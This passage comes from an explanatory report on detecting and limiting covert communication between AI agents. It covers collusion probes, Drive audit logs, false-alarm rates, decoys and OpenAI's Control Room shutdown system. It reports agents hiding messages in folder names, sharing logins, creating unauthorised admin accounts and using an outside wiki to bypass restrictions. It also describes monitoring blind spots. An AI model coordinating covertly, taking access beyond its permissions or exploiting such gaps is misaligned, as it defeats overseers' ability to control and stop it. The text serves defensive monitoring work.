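2. It compares the receiver's decision with the decision it makes when the state is blocked or replaced with an innocent one.
3. It looks for internal features that are rare or absent in innocent exchanges.

The monitor makes each check only if the state exceeded the threshold on the previous one. The comparison of decisions is especially useful because it can show that the exchange caused the behaviour. For example, if a bidder in an auction offers 88 on average after receiving a state from another bidder, and 100 when the monitor blocks it, the state lowered the average bid by 12, whatever the state contained. HELIOS, by contrast, counts a group as colluding if its members communicated and then all took a harmful action, without requiring proof that the communication was the cause.

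Kaur and colleagues tested this in simulated auctions with four small open-weight models, where a cartel of bidders tried to keep prices down. The average AUROC was 0.993 when sender and receiver used the same model and 0.854 when they used different models, whose internal states first have to be translated from one format to the other. With identical models, no single check averaged more than 0.82, so combining the checks clearly helped. The monitor learned only from innocent exchanges, so it did not need examples of an attack.

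Several features of the test made detection easier than it might be elsewhere. The researchers supplied the collusive signal and told the receiver to expect one, so the agents didn't have to invent their own. The monitor could always compare a suspicious decision with a matching innocent one, which a company may not have for real work. The AUROC figures also combine hidden collusion with cases where the cartel's intentions appeared in ordinary text, so they don't measure how well the monitor would detect hidden collusion alone.

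Agents that communicate only through a ticket tracker or a shared document can't pass internal states this way, because those services store text and files. The method matters more for a company that runs a team of agents on its own machines.

### Who can use these methods

Only a model's developer, or an operator that runs an open-weight model itself, can use probes. A company that rents its model can ask the developer to monitor it, but then relies on the developer to notice and report problems. If the company instead reads a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary could leave out a remark about another agent.

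SaaS providers and companies attacked by someone else's agents don't have access to the agents' reasoning or activations. Hugging Face therefore could not have used any of these methods in July, while OpenAI had both for the agents responsible.

Combining scores is also difficult when colluding agents belong to different companies. Each company could run a probe on its own agents and share only the scores, which would reveal less than sharing activations. But Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so a score of 2 may not mean the same thing for two companies' agents. The companies would first have to agree on a common scale, such as how rarely an honest agent scores that high.

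## Audit logs, false alarms and limits on shared writing

A company that can't see its agents' reasoning or activations can still get audit logs from the services they use. These logs can link two agents through a document that one edited and the other opened, but only if they record reads as well as edits and identify each agent. Someone also has to find that link among millions of ordinary entries.

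### What Google Drive records

Google's *Drive log events*, a help page for administrators, lists what Drive records about activity in a company's shared files. An entry can include the account that acted, the action, the time, the document's identifier, title and owner, and the app that made the request. Drive logs edits, renames, uploads, changes in who can see a document, and most views and downloads.

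When an agent reads a document through Google's API, Drive logs "Item content accessed" instead of a view or a download. A monitor that counts only views and downloads could therefore show no activity on a document that agents read every hour.

The listed fields include a document's title but not the text that someone added to it. To learn what an agent wrote, an investigator has to open the document or its version history. But if agents put messages in the names of Drive folders, as OpenAI's agents did in Artifactory, the log should contain the messages. Drive also logs the words in each search, so if agents searched for a shared marker, it would appear in the log.

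Google warns that Drive does not log everything. For example, it logs when people who haven't signed in edit or download a document, but not when they view one. A company can avoid this gap by requiring everyone to sign in before opening its documents.

When companies share documents, only the document owner's log records a view. If a supplier's agent opens a customer's document and the customer's agent then reads an answer in the supplier's document, the first view appears in the customer's log and the second in the supplier's. The two companies would have to combine their logs to follow the exchange in both directions. Even then, Drive names an outside account only if someone has shared the document with that account or with a group it belongs to.

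Google has said that administrators can search Drive events for six months at most. That would have been long enough for the OpenAI incident, since agents first wrote to Artifactory three months before the company disabled their message boards. But APT1's intrusions lasted nearly a year on average, and a company that wants to investigate one that long has to copy its logs elsewhere. A standard export from Drive holds at most 100,000 rows, which is 72 minutes of activity if agents generate two million entries a day. Companies with Google's more advanced investigation tool can export 30 million rows, or 15 days of activity at the same rate.

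Longer records also reduce employees' privacy somewhat. A document's title or a search for "redundancy terms" can reveal a lot about the person who typed it. Google lets administrators require a second person to approve bulk actions in the advanced tool and require investigators to give a reason for their actions there.

### Telling agents apart

Agents often act through someone else's account, so how much an investigator can learn from a log like Drive's depends on how the agent connects.

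| How the agent connects | Account in the log | App in the log | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| It controls an employee's browser | The employee's | Usually no separate app | Whether the employee or the agent acted |
| It uses an app that acts for the employee | The employee's | The agent's app | Which of the app's agents acted |
| It shares an account with other agents | The shared one | The agents' app | Which agent acted |
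| It has its own account | The agent's | The agent's app | Who gave it the task |

An administrator can allow an app to act for any employee. Drive then marks each of the app's actions as impersonation and records both the employee and the app, which separates an agent's edits from the employee's own. But an employee may have two agents in the same app, such as one that schedules meetings and one that drafts reports. If one reads what the other wrote in a document, the entries look like one agent returning to its own work. Drive often records a network address too, but both agents may have the same address if they connect through the same proxy server.

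If each agent had its own account, the company could draw a graph of which agents read each other's work, or shuffle the agents' names in a permutation test. It could also cut off one agent without stopping the rest. When an agent works through an employee's account, a company that inspects everything the agent does also inspects what the employee does there. Separate accounts would give employees some privacy while still letting the company monitor agents closely.

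An agent may run thousands of times, so the log also needs an identifier for each run and the name of the person who set the task. One way to do this is to give every run its own login that expires when the run ends. That takes engineering work, and it can be expensive with services that charge for each account.

Separate logins identify agents only if the agents don't share them or obtain others. After OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs in early July, it found that agents obtained anonymous access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year. The next day, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face logins on the message board for others to use. A monitor can look for a login that two runs use at once, and for new accounts that no administrator requested. Agents created two administrator accounts in Artifactory on 26 June, nine days before responders found an unauthorised user there.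 An alert for new administrator accounts might have led responders to these two much sooner.

### Two thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000,000 tool actions a day and 20 of these belong to a covert exchange. A detector catches 90% of the covert actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. These invented figures give:

- true alarms: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alarms: 1,999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000
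- share of alarms that are real: 18 / 2,018 ≈ 0.9%

If an analyst needs five minutes to review each alarm, one day's alarms take 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people. Analysts who find nothing in more than 99% of alarms are likely to start dismissing them quickly.

Catching all 20 covert actions would hardly help, because only 1% of the detector's alarms would be real. The company needs a much lower false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 18 honest actions in two million, or 0.0009%. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is this low, the company would have to run the detector on about 330,000 honest actions without a single false alarm.

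Passing alarms through several stages can reduce analysts' workload. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes. A model reviews what they flag, two further automated stages investigate, and people do the final review. In the invented example, suppose a second stage dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 100 false alarms and 17 true ones remain, so about 15% are real. The gain would be smaller if both stages tended to make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same odd but harmless comment.

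These checks take a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, although the figure varies widely between kinds of work.

An earlier OpenAI system produced few alarms for people to review. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the system had analysed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none triggered the highest level. That is roughly seven alerts a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. A small team could review that many, but the number of alerts doesn't measure how many problems the system missed.

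### Grouping actions by agent, object and reader

OpenAI's system judged whole sessions instead of single actions. OpenAI argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, because it does not reveal where a series of actions is heading. A covert exchange is harder still to catch because it spans at least two agents' sessions. A monitor that reviews each session separately may detect one agent leaving a note and another opening a document, but could miss the link between them.

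The company can instead group actions by the agent that wrote, the object it wrote to and the agent that read the object. Suppose the 2,000,000 daily actions fall into 40,000 such groups of 50 actions each, and all 20 covert actions are in one group. The company uses the same detector but now investigates a group only when the detector has flagged several actions in it.

| Flags needed in a group | False alarms a day | Chance of catching 20 covert actions | Chance of catching 2 covert actions |
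|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,950 | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 2 | About 47 | Almost 100% | 82% |
| 3 | About 0.8 | Almost 100% | 4% |

An honest group has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.002% chance of three. Requiring three flags therefore almost eliminates false alarms and still catches the exchange of 20 actions. However, it would miss most exchanges of only two actions. To catch four in five of those, the company would have to accept 47 false alarms a day.

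The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but they often aren't. If a new ticket template triggers one false flag, it may trigger 50 in the same group. An analyst can dismiss those 50 flags together, but the group still raises an alarm. The company could reduce this problem by counting flags with the same cause only once.

The monitor can also group actions badly. Agents that use a new document for every note would spread one exchange across many groups, so it makes sense to count flags for each pair of agents as well as for each document. A document with 30 readers belongs to 30 groups, so one false flag counts in all of them. Shared logins, by contrast, put several agents' actions in the same group.

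### Limiting what agents can write

A company can also give agents fewer ways to leave messages, which reduces false alarms by making ordinary behavior more predictable. For instance, if no agent is allowed to write to a package repository, even one successful write needs an explanation, whatever it contains.

Read-only access suits agents that only need to fetch things, like most users of a package repository. But an agent that can no longer upload files may still be able to leave a message. For example, OpenAI's restrictions on Artifactory in early July still let agents create folders and write messages in the folder names. The company has to test everything an agent can still create, rename or change.

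Read-only access is more disruptive in a ticket tracker, because an agent that fixes a bug could no longer report the fix and a person would have to copy the result into the ticket. Read-only access also does little to protect privacy, since the agent can still read customer records and may have another tool that sends data out.

A less drastic option is to replace free text with fields in a fixed format. If an agent can only choose among eight statuses for a ticket, each update carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten updates a day carry at most 30 bits, not counting information in their timing. This applies Lampson's strict format for bills to tickets and has the same weakness, since even a few bits can carry a damaging secret.

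With fixed statuses, the comment "Fixed the crash on empty orders" becomes "Fixed," and the agent that writes the release notes can't tell what was fixed. The company could keep a comment field that people can read and other agents can't. But then a person would have to tell the release-notes agent what had changed, and the company would lose some of the benefit of connecting agents through the tracker.

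Giving every run its own storage prevents notes saved there from reaching other runs. It also cuts agents off from useful information, such as the results agents shared in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment. A coding agent with an empty store may have to repeat work that another run has finished. For privacy, separate storage is mostly an advantage, because a customer's details from one run don't remain where the next can find them.

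Separate storage does not guarantee that runs are isolated. In 2026 OpenAI built offline environments for training and testing its leading models and had its strongest models look for weaknesses in them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication across isolated tasks among their findings. Runs that don't share files may still share hardware, networks or supporting services, so a company has to test the isolation.

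Rate limits cap how often agents can write. Like counts of messages, they work better on shared locations than on individual agents. A limit of 50 new entries an hour for a whole location would have slowed OpenAI's main board within its first hours. A per-agent limit low enough to do the same might also have stopped ordinary work.

Honest agents are most likely to reach such a limit when they are most needed, such as when an outage means 200 tickets need updates. The company can let a person raise the limit temporarily. Rate limits don't stop agents that rarely write, but they make it hard for hundreds of agents to organise a complicated project through one location.

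These limits apply only to services the company controls. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that left messages on an outside public wiki. When the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages alphabetically, one agent made a backup page with a name that would put it near the end. OpenAI's restrictions on Artifactory could not have affected those pages. Researchers connected some of the activity to OpenAI through network addresses and the name of its web-fetching service. To prevent agents from leaving such messages, an operator has to control which outside sites they can write to, but an agent doing web research may have a legitimate reason to submit forms on many of them.

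### Decoys and unexpected replies

A decoy object is a document, folder or ticket that no honest agent has a reason to touch. It can raise an alarm as soon as an agent opens or edits it, whereas a decoy secret reveals theft when someone uses it. For example, a company might create a ticket in a project with no assigned agents and watch the ticket for comments.

Decoy files should cause fewer false alarms than a detector that examines every action, but some will occur. An agent that indexes all the company's documents for its search tool will open the decoys too. Drive may also load files near the one a person is previewing and log this as "Item content prefetched", even if the person never sees them. These entries would trigger an alert set for every event on a decoy file. An alert set only for edits would cause fewer false alarms, but it would miss agents that only read.

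Decoy tickets can also clutter employees' search results, and an employee who opens a decoy out of curiosity may have to explain why to the security team. The company can limit both problems by placing decoys where agents can find them but people rarely look.

Another approach is to leave a message for agents and see whether any answer. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with agents that were not their own. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, they describe a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that tried to look up places in China on the map service Amap between 28 September and 8 October. The researchers used an inbox to communicate with them. Amir (2026), in *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, reports that the agents wrote back and that Tencent admitted it had been testing them. The agents had made more than 2,600 attempts to get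 past Amap's defences in those 11 days.

Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that the agents collaborated. An agent may answer a stranger because it treats any text it finds as a request, much as it might follow a planted instruction. The company should therefore treat a reply as a reason to check whom else the agent has contacted, not as proof of coordination.

If agents find a decoy message board during training, it could also encourage the behavior it is meant to detect, as the first real board may have done at OpenAI. Operators would do better to use decoys only in tests of finished models, where the agents can't learn from them.

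### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's incident report includes several of these measures. The company is setting a minimum level of monitoring for all its research systems, covering accounts and permissions, network traffic and the systems that control other machines. It is also adding sensors on the machines themselves, tripwires based on deception, and automatic tests of whether its controls still work. OpenAI does not say what the tripwires look like or how often they go off.

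OpenAI is also writing escalation rules that more directly address what went wrong on 27 June, when responders identified the message board and let the run continue. The rules will list unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as a possible reason to escalate. They will also define how severe each kind of behaviour is, which teams must respond and who can decide to stop a run. Responders would then not have to judge whether a port sweep was normal for a hacking test, because the message board itself could be a reason to escalate.

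Under the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run unless they can rule out a real problem in time. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule will also stop some harmless experiments, and a company with thousands of false alarms a day could not work this way. OpenAI limits interruptions by paging people only for the most severe alerts.

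In November 2026, OpenAI described a system for stopping models quickly. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects all research work that uses a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or end a job. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) cites an alert that failed to trigger the expected stop as one reason for the new procedures.

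凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works:

1. A monitoring system decides that a job must stop and sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
2. When the job next asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

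The software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again. An agent therefore can't keep running by disabling Control Room. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its leading models, so a fault could interrupt all of that research. OpenAI is extending the system to other research, but its public products use separate shutdown procedures.

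Control Room's monitors can also pause a job without waiting for a person if the risk is high enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Automatic stopping suits a clear rule such as a ban on internet access. Deciding whether two agents are coordinating improperly usually takes more judgement, so a person is more likely to be involved.

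When people have to decide, the alert and the decision can each take up to 30 minutes, so the whole process can take just over an hour, of which the 35-second shutdown is about 1%. At the pace of the main board's first six hours, agents would post more than 300 messages in that time. The process would still be much faster than on 19 July, when OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

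The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that an hour is achievable. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model, which had used real outside accounts and services without permission. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Stopping a job doesn't remove the messages it has left, and later agents may find them, as they did at OpenAI in July. Responders therefore also have to find where the stopped agent wrote and block other runs from those places. They need to keep a copy for investigators, as OpenAI did when it took the first Artifactory server offline.
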